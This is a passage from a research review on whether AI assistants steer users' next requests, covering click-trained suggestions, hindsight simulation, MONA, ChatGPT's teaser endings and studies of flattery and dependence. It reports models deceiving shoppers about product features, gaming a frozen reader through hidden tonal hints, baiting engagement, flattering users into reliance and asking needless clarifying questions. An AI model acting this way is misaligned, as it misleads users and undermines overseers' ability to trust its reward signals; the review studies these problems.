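In a seven-day test, each version received 5% of the traffic. Training the model to imitate clicked suggestions raised the click rate by 25% over the prompted version. The full method, which added reinforcement learning, raised it by 34%, so most of the gain came from imitation. A language model and six human experts separately assessed the suggestions and found about 0.8 more useful ones per set of three, so the model hadn't simply learned to write clickbait.

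The reward model picked the clicked suggestion in about 68% of pairs, and its accuracy barely changed over four weeks of new user data. But when the suggestions came from a model trained on the reward model's own choices, accuracy fell to 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. As training moves the suggestion model away from the logged suggestions, the reward model's scores become a poorer guide even to clicks.

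Yin and colleagues call feeding new data back into training a virtuous cycle. It can be one if clicks mostly reflect usefulness, but it also means that one version of the assistant writes requests for the user and later versions are trained on the user's acceptance of them.

This loop is limited because these pipelines train the suggestions, not the response above them, so they can't teach an assistant to leave something out of its answer and offer it afterwards. If the same model wrote both and a click raised the score of the whole text, an incomplete answer with a tempting offer could score higher than a complete one.

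### Quality instead of clicks

Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), researchers at the online retailer Alibaba, point out in *Quality Over Clicks* that people click on suggested questions the assistant can't answer, and on ones with false premises, such as an impossible price. They therefore multiply three scores to set the reward for a shopping assistant's suggestions: whether the assistant can answer, whether the content is realistic, and whether the suggestion adds something to the conversation. As a result, a suggestion the assistant can't answer gets no reward, even if people would click on it.

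In offline tests, all the suggestions in a set met the three standards for 86% of queries, up from 37% for the untrained model. Online, a measure of chat activity was 6.8% higher than with a version from ordinary reinforcement learning, orders were 8.5% higher and the value of sales was 12.8% higher. At least in this shop, the company got more engagement without rewarding clicks directly.

This removes clicks from the reward, but the model still starts by imitating sets in which a user clicked something, partly because a new product has too few clicks to train a reliable predictor. Sun and colleagues also judge success by engagement and sales, so outer selection could still favour suggestions that shape what people want to buy. A suggestion that adds a brand or a budget moves the conversation forward, but it may also settle a question the shopper hadn't yet considered.

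### Rating a response after its consequences

Clicks and replies are easy to observe, and they are mostly commercial outcomes. Other researchers also want to score responses by later events, but their reason is that raters make mistakes when they judge too early.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that asking people how helpful a response was really asks them to predict its consequences. The response can influence that prediction. Liang and colleagues distinguish two estimates of the user's eventual benefit U:

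- foresight value = E[ U ], given what the person believes after the response
- hindsight value = E[ U ], given what a separate simulator holds to be true

For example, suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of those on sale has it. Buying a suitable television is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. A response that falsely claims one has 8K might leave the shopper 90% sure that it does, so they expect buying it to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest response leads them to buy nothing, for 0. The false response therefore scores higher on foresight, which uses the value the shopper expects (0.8 against 0), but lower on hindsight, which uses the actual result (−1 against 0).

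In RLHS, or reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the evaluator compares the assistant's responses after seeing a simulation of what they led to. A simulated user talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, then another language model simulates what happens next. The researchers applied this to shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on courses, with 11,000 preference pairs for each.

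In the shopping setting, the user chose among three products, each with a price and eight features. The assistant could see all these details, but the user had to ask for them. Training on immediate ratings made simulated users more satisfied while their true benefit fell below zero. One model trained this way claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The model trained with hindsight said that none of the products had it.

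Liang and colleagues then tested the trained models on 200 people, who rated the assistant once after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at once (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

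The immediate ratings hardly differed, so a company that looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer the honest model. This is strong evidence that a bad response can make a good first impression on real people, although the participants chose from fixed questions and read answers the models had written in advance. It also supports the argument that approval for a single response can reward a model for influencing the user.

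### Scoring a response by simulated later turns

Scoring a response without considering what follows can also undervalue a useful question. If a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words, the best response may be to ask whether to keep punctuation. A judge who sees only that response may prefer a complete program based on guesses.

*CollabLLM* deals with this by letting the conversation continue. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a fixed goal, such as a particular document to write, and talks to the assistant for a few more turns. The score for the original response is the average, over several simulated continuations, of

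task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

Task success depends on the final answer. The length term penalizes the text the user has to read and write, and λ sets how heavily. Another language model rates how interactive the conversation was. In the text-file example, a judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the program full of guesses. The clarifying question did much better when later turns counted toward the score, because the simulated user answered it and the next program was right.

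The developers trained Llama-3.1-8B on writing, coding and mathematics, and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. One trained version solved 16.5% of the mathematics problems, up from 12.5%, and its interactivity score for writing rose from 62 to 92. Looking two turns ahead gave the best balance between quality and computation.

Another 201 people wrote a document with one of the assistants over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. The time saving distinguishes this result from Chai's. Chai's continuation label gives credit for any question that keeps the user talking, needed or not, whereas CollabLLM's score applies a penalty that the question must outweigh by improving the final answer.

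The interactivity term weakens this protection because it rewards engagement even when the task doesn't need it. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%. But it also became more likely to ask for clarification it didn't need, answering only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

### Why approval based on outcomes let gaming return

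Farquhar and colleagues found a danger in this kind of look-ahead. In one of their two-step tasks, a model is supposed to rewrite some information without a detail that the next step must not use, then make a decision from the rewritten version. MONA had prevented the model from hiding the detail in the rewritten version. The researchers then changed only the source of approval for the first step. They gave the rewritten version to a frozen copy of the model, which made the decision, and used the result as the score instead of a language model's judgment of the rewriting.

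The gaming came back when the model learned to hint at the forbidden detail through the tone of its rewriting, and the frozen copy responded to that tone. Freezing the second model removes any incentive for the first to coordinate with its future self, but the first model still has an incentive to influence whatever reads its output.

An assistant's user is in the same position as the frozen copy. Training doesn't update the user, but the user reads the response and acts on it. Scoring the response by that action therefore rewards it for what it got the user to do.

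Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves only steps that would help them do so. Their main experiments used a looser version, in which the overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the AI carries on. Simulating the outcome is riskier, especially if the AI carries out the later steps. In the method that depends most on outcomes, the overseer watches the real outcome and assigns credit as ordinary reinforcement learning would, which removes the benefit of MONA.

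CollabLLM is among the riskier methods because the assistant takes part in the simulated continuation. RLHS ends its simulation after the user's decision, which leaves less opportunity for a plan over several turns. Chai's labels come from real people, though they are based on only the next one or two messages.

### Whether the two sides conflict

Liang and colleagues argue that a model trained with hindsight has no incentive to distort the outcome, because the simulator works out the facts without relying on the response. They are right about the facts, since a response can't change a television's resolution. But the outcome also depends on which television the simulated user buys, and the response influences that choice.

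Whether this influence is a problem depends on the final measure. The shopping experiment compares the purchase with a requirement that the user had before the conversation began, so an assistant can score well by helping the user buy the right thing. Talking everyone out of buying, much as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant discouraged trips, would have avoided the −1 but earned an average of 0, less than the hindsight model's 0.43. In Farquhar and colleagues' task, by contrast, using the forbidden detail improved the measured result, so looking further ahead rewarded what the designers wanted to prevent.

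The two findings are therefore compatible. Hindsight protects against responses that fool the rater, including single-step tricks that MONA can't prevent. MONA protects against responses that set up a later step to score well on a bad measure, a problem that hindsight can make worse. An assistant could have both problems.

Some of the apparent conflict also comes from comparisons that the experiments left out. RLHS beat training on ratings from users who couldn't see the product details. A rater who had those details would have caught the false 8K claim without simulating anything. CollabLLM beat rewards for immediate helpfulness and task success, but its experiments didn't test a reward based on an overseer's forecast of whether a clarifying question would be worth asking. MONA recommends this kind of approval, which might have rewarded the same questions.

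Researchers still disagree about cases where nobody can judge a response in advance. An overseer may not know whether an explanation will make sense to a particular beginner, but the beginner's next message would show whether it did. In a direct reply to RLHS, Farquhar and colleagues argue that for future superhuman models it will be safer to keep scoring responses by an overseer's foresight and to address sycophancy in other ways, such as giving overseers AI help. The RLHS experiments used small models on simple purchases, so the two groups are partly giving advice about different kinds of models.

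For an assistant that recommends televisions, the evidence favours simulated hindsight over an immediate rating, but it doesn't support using replies or clicks as the outcome. Those labels record only the user's reaction to the response, so there is no independent standard to show whether the user was misled.

Simulation is safer than labels from real people in one respect, because a model can't gain from a weakness that the simulated user lacks. CollabLLM's simulated user keeps the same goal throughout, so training doesn't reward the assistant for changing it. Real users' goals can change. One participant praised the trained assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of", which was welcome in that case. But if the reward had come from that participant's next click, training could have rewarded the assistant for changing the participant's aims to get the click.

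## Do deployed assistants steer follow-up questions, and did training cause it?

ChatGPT often ends a response by offering to do more. In early March 2026, many of these offers became teasers that hinted at information the response had left out. The teasers led at least some people to ask for things they hadn't planned to. Their cause is harder to establish, because only OpenAI knows exactly how it trained the models and what instructions it gave them.

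### From closing questions to teasers

The earlier complaint was about closing questions. TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* describes a writer who tried a switch in the settings and then an instruction not to ask follow-up questions. Neither made a difference, but an instruction never to end a response with a question worked. In PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (March 11, 2026), a writer who had spent months with rival assistants was relieved to find the questions gone, which puts the habit in 2025.

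By the time PCWorld published its article, other users had found a worse problem, which was that some responses seemed to hold something back. On March 3, OpenAI had released a new version of ChatGPT's most-used model. Its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), promised fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and better conversational flow, and said the changes directly reflected user feedback. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed on March 5, and Reddit users began sharing the responses on March 7. In an example from MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait*, an answer about a haircut ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make with wolf cuts" without saying what the mistake was. Some users complained that the promised information didn't exist or that ChatGPT never gave it to them.

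TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* shows how such an ending can change the next request. The site's AI editor asked about heart valve replacement and got a complete answer. ChatGPT then offered four more topics, including famous people who had had the operation ("there are quite a few"). The editor had been ready to stop, but wondered who these people were and spent half an hour reading about celebrities. This is only one anecdote, but it is a clear case, because the editor hadn't thought of the question until ChatGPT suggested it.

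On March 16, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that "reduces teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…", according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). On May 5, it made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model and said this version asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. OpenAI gave no figures for either change.

The March teasers seem to have stopped since then, but the ordinary offers seem to have continued. *ChatGPT Complete Answers* (2026), published in late September on the personal blog Life Happens!, still gave advice on how to stop the offers. Since August, ChatGPT's homepage has also suggested requests to some paying users before a conversation begins, based on their past conversations and connected tools.

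### A test without the system prompt

Some people on Twitter thought reinforcement learning had taught the models to write teasers. The other main possible cause is the system prompt, the instructions a company puts before every conversation, which users normally don't see. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a personal post by a researcher about to join the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested these explanations by giving models questions without a system prompt.

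The researcher began with "How can I rake my yard?", a question known to produce teasers on the ChatGPT website. In 450 runs across GPT-5 models, no answer contained one. The researcher then collected 864 answers from eight models to questions from AlpacaEval, a standard set of test instructions. Another language model sorted the answers into those with engagement bait, those that offered extra work, and those that just answered or asked for clarification. It labelled three answers as bait, but the researcher read them and disagreed.

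| Model | Answers | Bait | Plain offer of more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 0% | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 126 | 0% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 0% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 0% | 70.6% |

The post also cites timing as evidence that the teasers came from shared instructions rather than training. They seemed to appear in several ChatGPT models at once, and they disappeared from all those models together. The researcher could still produce them on March 16 but not on March 17. A company can change shared instructions for several models in minutes, whereas retraining them all would take much longer. The researcher admits that the evidence for a simultaneous start is speculative, since it is based on when people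 began to complain on Twitter.

Together, these results make it likely that a system prompt was the immediate trigger. If a model gives no teasers in 450 runs, its true rate on that question is very probably below 0.7%. TechRadar's editor, by contrast, was seeing follow-up bait after almost every response. The evidence is weaker for some models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave only 33 answers, so its true rate could be as high as 9%.

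At least some of the AlpacaEval runs probably took place after the March 16 update, because OpenAI didn't bring GPT-5.4 mini to ChatGPT until March 18. If that update changed GPT-5.3 itself and not just its instructions, and OpenAI also changed the version it offers to developers, the test would have found no teasers whether the prompt or training had caused them. OpenAI hasn't said whether it changed the model or the instructions. The evidence still favours the prompt, because the teasers stopped in the other models at the same time, even though the release note mentions only GPT-5.3 Instant.

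### Why a system prompt doesn't clear training

The researcher adds that reinforcement learning may have left the models with a latent tendency to write teasers, which a prompt could trigger by accident. An instruction to "keep the conversation going" could produce a polite question from one model and a cliffhanger from another, depending on what each had learned. A test without a prompt can't detect this tendency because nothing would trigger it.

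If OpenAI tried several prompts on live users and kept the one that got the most replies or return visits, this outer selection would reward steering even though no training update did. MediaCat UK similarly speculates that teasers may have spread because people in tests asked more follow-up questions after seeing them. There is no direct evidence for this. A badly worded instruction that nobody tested for engagement would explain the episode just as well, and OpenAI's quick reversal fits an accident slightly better.

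The plain offers need a different explanation, because the models made them with no system prompt. They must come from something the models learned, which could be example answers written by developers, user ratings, or both. If training on consumer engagement were the main cause, we would expect the model closest to the consumer product to make the most offers. But GPT-5.3 Chat, apparently the developer version of ChatGPT's GPT-5.3 Instant, made far fewer than the two small GPT-5.4 models. This counts a little against the engagement explanation, although the models differ in many other ways.

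The line between an offer and a teaser is also blurry. OpenAI listed "If you want…" as teaser-style phrasing, but many ordinary offers start that way. The researcher's test would probably have counted the heart valve list as a plain offer, yet TechRadar's editor lost half an hour because of that ending. So the zeros in the table don't mean that these models never tempt users into another request on their own.

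### Engagement hooks in EUDAIMONIA

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, uses a broader definition, in which an engagement hook is anything a model does, without being asked, to prolong the conversation, bring the user back later or make them emotionally dependent on it. Examples include cliffhangers, reminders that the assistant is always available, and more warmth than the request calls for. The test covers nine kinds of behaviour, including hooks, flattery and failing to disclose that the assistant is an AI.

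The researchers built a set of 969 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Of these, 322 are real messages, and the rest are rewritten versions of real ones. The researchers mostly checked a message for a behaviour only if ChatGPT's original reply or one of three older models had already shown it, which gave them 3,147 checks. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged whether each new model's reply showed the behaviour. The percentages are therefore failure rates on messages chosen because they tend to cause trouble, not estimates of how often users meet the behaviour.

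Huang and colleagues released the messages and results for 22 models in May 2026 and later added four models from September. Some of the overall results are:

| Model | Checks failed, all nine behaviours |
|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% |
| Grok-3 | 67.3% |

On engagement hooks alone, Grok-4.7 again had the lowest rate, more than 50 percentage points below the worst model's. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 36.3% of these checks, and still failed 34.1% when allowed to reason at length before replying.

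These models had no system prompt either. Claude Opus 4.6 produced no bait in 33 AlpacaEval answers but used some kind of hook in more than a third of the EUDAIMONIA checks. The results are compatible because EUDAIMONIA counts much milder behaviour and uses chatty, often personal messages that had already drawn hooks from other models. Still, the EUDAIMONIA results show that models can produce hooks without any instruction to prolong the conversation. Grok went from the highest overall failure rate to the lowest in 19 months, which suggests that developers can reduce such behaviour in the model itself. Huang and colleagues didn't compare training methods, so their results can't show whether preference training caused the hooks or helped to remove them.

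Hooks are also hard to score consistently. When the researchers reworded messages without changing their meaning, the verdict on hooks changed in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than for any other behaviour. Two people agreed on 95% of the hooks they both judged. Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched people's 82.5% of the time, but GPT-5.4's matched only 57.5% of the time, not much better than chance. Small differences between models on this measure probably mean very little.

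The test also covers later turns, using 229 conversations that the researchers have kept private. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra still had the lowest failure rates, at 20.1% and 24.0%. But the user's messages are fixed in advance, taken from what real people once wrote to ChatGPT, so a hook in a model's reply can't change the next message. The test therefore measures attempts to prolong a conversation but not whether they work.

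### What users write after a model's question

*What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, October 2026) analyzed questions that assistants had asked in four public sets of conversations. It classed questions such as "What assumptions are you making?" as "curiosity-oriented", unlike "Would you like me to continue?", which only keeps the conversation moving. Curiosity-oriented questions made up 17–28% of the total.

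The researchers matched each curiosity-oriented question with a different kind of question from the same model family on the same broad topic. They chose the match whose earlier conversation was most similar, for example in the length of the user's previous messages. They then compared what the two users wrote next.

In the three sets with replies from real models, another language model judged the user's next message to show curiosity about 10 to 14 percentage points more often after a curiosity-oriented question. Users also wrote 3 to 11 more words, but they didn't consistently ask more questions. The share who asked any question rose by 2 points in WildChat and fell by 3.5 points in another set. In the fourth set, where people had written the assistant's replies, most of the differences were small.

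This fits the idea that how a response ends affects what the user asks for next, not only whether they reply. But people who were already thinking hard about a topic may have led the model to ask more thoughtful questions, and then kept thinking hard. Matching on the length and style of earlier messages only partly removes this problem, and Borah and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation. The logs also come from older models.

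The evidence for lasting effects is less convincing. The researchers followed conversations over five later messages. Users who had been asked curiosity-oriented questions showed less curiosity than the other group in the first three messages, about the same in the fourth, and 1.4 points more in the fifth. The late rise, which the researchers find encouraging, could easily be noise because the 1,861 messages were divided among five positions and two groups.

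For ChatGPT's offers, the study's main limitation is that it compares questions with other questions, so it can't show what users would have written if the response had ended without an offer. A company could find out by deleting the final offer from a random half of responses and comparing the users' next requests.

Borah and colleagues also showed 50 people a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curiosity-oriented question in reply to the same message. Participants usually preferred the direct answer, but more often said that the curiosity-oriented question made them want to keep exploring. If most raters also prefer direct answers, training on their approval should make a model ask fewer questions. An offer at the end of a full answer is different because the user already has what they wanted and can easily ignore the offer. Approval training may therefore leave such offers in place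 even if raters don't particularly like them.

### What companies say they optimize

OpenAI says it doesn't aim for long conversations. It added reminders to take a break in August 2025, and 9to5Mac (2025) reported at the time that the company measures success by return visits, not session length. OpenAI had already promised, after the GPT-4o episode, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

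If OpenAI follows this policy, it has little reason to want teasers that prolong one conversation and irritate people. But it may still have a reason to want offers that bring people back, including offers that make them more reliant. Since August 2026, the company has ranked recommended plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other services, partly by whether people keep using them after installing them. That ranking isn't a training signal for responses, and none of these statements covers whether OpenAI trains responses on users' replies or on whether they accept an offer. Such training is feasible, since Chai has trained a reward model on replies, and Baidu and ByteDance have trained follow-up suggestions on clicks.

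### Sponsored questions and advertising

The search company Perplexity has gone furthest in selling suggested follow-up questions to advertisers. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI launches ad program with sponsored follow-up questions* gives the example "How can I use Indeed to enhance my job search?", a suggested question sponsored by the job site Indeed. According to The Keyword's *Perplexity tests ‘sponsored follow-up question’ ads*, advertisers paid for the number of times a question appeared, not for clicks. Perplexity's head of business development said that 40% of users click on related questions and that the format helps users work out what to ask next.

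Perplexity's advertisers paid to put particular requests in front of the user, so the motive doesn't have to be inferred from the assistant's behaviour, and training had nothing to do with it. Perplexity said that the ads didn't affect the answer to the user's original question, but even if that is true, they could still influence what the user asks next.

EMARKETER reports that Perplexity stopped accepting new advertisers in October 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Pulling Sponsored Answers From AI Platform*, executives said in February 2026 that they had no plans to pursue advertising further and argued that users need to believe they are getting the best possible answer. In a survey that EMARKETER cites, 63% of US adults said that ads in AI search results make them trust the results less. Steering users toward advertisers therefore has a commercial cost as well as a benefit.

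OpenAI, by contrast, has been testing ads since January 2026, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Perplexity Rolls Back AI Ads to Prioritize User Experience* notes, while Anthropic has kept its chatbot free of them. OpenAI extended its ads to Australia, New Zealand and Canada in April and to the UK in June, but only for people on its free plan and its cheaper Go plan. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents. Clicking one of these ads starts a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business, so the user's next request goes to a seller. In October, OpenAI added a new visual ad format, described in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). Neither format is a paid follow-up question like Perplexity's.

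Companies still have a commercial reason to shape requests. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to interpret what a user wants over several turns and then runs an auction for the ad space. A user who moves from asking about back pain to asking which chair to buy presumably becomes more valuable to advertisers. A response that prompts this move could earn the company money even if nobody designed it to.

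It's unclear whether OpenAI acts on this incentive. The March teasers appeared a couple of months after the ad tests began, but teasers about haircut mistakes and celebrity surgery aren't obvious ways to sell anything. The gradual rollout of ads could help test this. If advertising influences the offers, ChatGPT should have started making more offers, or more offers about shopping, when ads reached each country, and the change should be smaller on the plans without ads.

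### Separating the prompt from the training

OpenAI could test the rival explanations with four sets of answers. It would need two saved copies of the same model, one from just before preference training, when the model can already follow instructions, and one from just after. Each copy would answer the same questions with and without the system prompt that ChatGPT used in early March. People who didn't know which version had written an answer would count the teasers and the plain offers separately. The share of answers with teasers might, to invent some numbers, look like this:

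| | No system prompt | March system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0% | 2% |
| After preference training | 0% | 30% |

In this case, the prompt adds 2 percentage points before preference training and 30 afterwards. The prompt triggers the teasers, but preference training has made the model much more likely to write them in response. If the model produced teasers 30% of the time with the prompt both before and after training, the prompt alone would explain them. For plain offers, the column without a prompt matters more, since the models make those offers without one. A rise from 5% to 50% in that column would mean preference training had taught the model to make them.

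Even then, OpenAI would have to find out which part of preference training was responsible, because the training combines many reward signals. OpenAI could repeat the training without thumbs-up data, then without labels based on replies or return visits, if it uses any, and see which change makes the offers less common.

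## Do users' beliefs and reliance change from one request to the next?

A response that changes what users believe, or how much they rely on the assistant, can affect many later requests, while a teaser may lead to one extra request. Training favours such a response only if it scores higher. Evidence for steering therefore has to show both that the response affects the user and that it receives more approval.

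Randomized experiments give the best evidence because they assign people to assistants at random. Records of real conversations include rarer and more serious cases, but they make it harder to tell what the assistant caused.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Three experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, come closest to showing changes in both beliefs and reliance. They included 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally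 acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

These are the estimated differences between people who got support and people who got criticism, on seven-point scales:

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
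| Rated the response's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would come back with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

These experiments found both effects on the user (the first two rows) and gains in approval (the last two). The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support. A user asking an assistant to draft that letter would presumably ask for something different after being flattered.

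People trusted the reply less and rated it lower when they were told an AI had written it than when they thought a person had. But the reply influenced their judgment just as much in both cases. Users may therefore rate an assistant lower because it is an AI and still carry its view of the situation into their next request.

The experiments don't show whether participants approved because the supportive reply had convinced them or simply because they enjoyed the support.

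The experiments also had no neutral assistant, so the criticism may have caused part of the difference. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering assistant with one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering assistant didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, so the two results don't contradict each other, but together they suggest that some of the earlier effect came from criticism making people doubt themselves.

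This matters less for training than for psychology. If one candidate response criticises the user and another supports them, training favours the supportive one even if a neutral response would have had the same effect on the user's beliefs.

### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest experiment on flattery, with 1,364 people over three weeks. They randomly assigned participants to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations with it about personal matters in which they might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

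Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their assistant and to people close to them. They still preferred friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale with the flattering assistant than with the neutral one. This difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.19). If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the flattered group would lean further toward the AI than one from the neutral group about 55% of the time.

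That effect is small, but approval also rose. The flattered participants found their conversations more helpful, felt better after them and felt more understood. The researchers erased the chat history after every conversation, so any lasting change had to be in the user, not the assistant. Carroll and colleagues' user state θ was meant to capture this kind of change.

The results for beliefs were mostly null. Compared with the neutral group, flattered participants were no less intellectually humble (d = 0.01) and no more certain of their views, and they didn't rate themselves significantly higher against the average person (d = 0.06). They spent about as much time with other people (d = −0.03) but were a little less satisfied with that time (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). A statistical analysis suggested that feeling understood accounted for about 59% of the shift toward asking the AI for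 advice. That figure is tentative because the researchers didn't randomly assign who felt understood. Together, these results are better evidence that flattery increases reliance than that it changes beliefs.

Flattery may also make some requests less likely. In another of their experiments, with 592 people, those who had just talked to the flattering assistant were more likely to feel that they had discussed the problem enough (d = 0.26). They also expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand would take more effort (d = 0.18). Such a user might drop the subject for now and bring the next problem to the assistant rather than to a friend. Flattery could then score badly on a label based on whether the user replies, but well on a retention metric.

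### Heavy use and dependence

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI and MIT, studied dependence more directly in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

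People who used the chatbot more each day ended the trial more emotionally dependent on it, lonelier and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels on these measures. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone who was becoming lonelier for other reasons may have turned to the chatbot more. This finding is therefore only a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized trial.

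The randomized comparisons gave small and mixed results. After adjusting for time spent, people with the expressive voice were less dependent than those who used text (a coefficient of −0.11, on a five-point scale). People assigned personal topics were also slightly less dependent than those who chose their own (−0.06). The adjustment makes the first result harder to interpret because the voice affected how long people talked, with averages of 6.2 minutes a day for the expressive voice and 4.4 for text.

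Average use across the whole group stayed close to 5.3 minutes a day throughout, with no sign of a growing habit, although the instructions encouraged steady use. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so they couldn't measure the effect of using one. The trial offers weak evidence that a chatbot's responses can make people more dependent, and it didn't test whether such responses win more approval.

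### Opinions after a conversation

Conversations with assistants can change political opinions. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 people in the US each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed a policy topic, and the rest talked about travel. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers about US policy moved by an average of 0.94 points, and answers about how chatbots should behave moved by 1.30. Some of that movement comes from people answering inconsistently, but opinions shifted significantly more in the policy group than in the travel group. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

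These changes may have been improvements. Hewitt and colleagues compared them with results from deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it and questions experts before answering again. Policies that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models. People who talked about travel showed no such pattern.

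The match was only partial. Opinions became less spread out in the polls but not after people talked with a model, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed about the same. The experiment measured opinions right after one conversation, so it can't show whether the changes lasted. Although 72% of participants enjoyed the conversation, Hewitt and colleagues didn't test whether the most persuasive responses were also the most popular, so the experiment is strong evidence of an effect on users but not of a gain in approval.

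A small experiment suggests that persuasion can reduce approval. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people discuss whether economic growth helps the environment. One chatbot always disagreed with them, one always agreed, and one gave arguments for both sides. The disagreeing chatbot changed the stated opinions of 59% of its users, compared with 31% for the balanced one and 33% for the agreeing one, but people trusted it least. If trust affected the training score, per-request optimization would favour the agreeing chatbot, which changed fewer minds than the disagreeing one.

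The agreeing chatbot did affect what people wrote afterwards. Participants next discussed the topic with a person who, unknown to them, worked for the researchers and followed a script. Those who had used the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of exchanges, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the disagreeing one. A chatbot's manner can therefore affect what someone writes in their next conversation without changing their opinion. With fewer than 30 people in each group, though, the exact percentages are uncertain. The difference in opinion change between the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots wasn't statistically significant.

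### How users rated conversations that could disempower them

An experiment can't easily include people in serious trouble, so the evidence about them comes from records of real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their own value judgments, or leading them to act against their values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the risk in the rest from "none" to "severe".

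Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which includes Claude confirming a delusion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases together made up roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Clear signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of all conversations. These are probably underestimates, because people who realise later that they made a mistake may never come back to say so.

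In some of the conversations, users kept relying on Claude from one request to the next. In one group of these conversations, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, apparently sent its words with little or no change, and came straight back for the next message. This went on for 50 to 100 exchanges or more. But these users were asking for scripts, so we can't tell from the records how much of the habit Claude created.

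The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. All three kinds of potentially disempowering conversation got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did conversations in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. But when users showed signs that they had acted against their own values, the share of thumbs-ups was well below average. One group of these users had sent messages that Claude had drafted and then said things like "it wasn't me".

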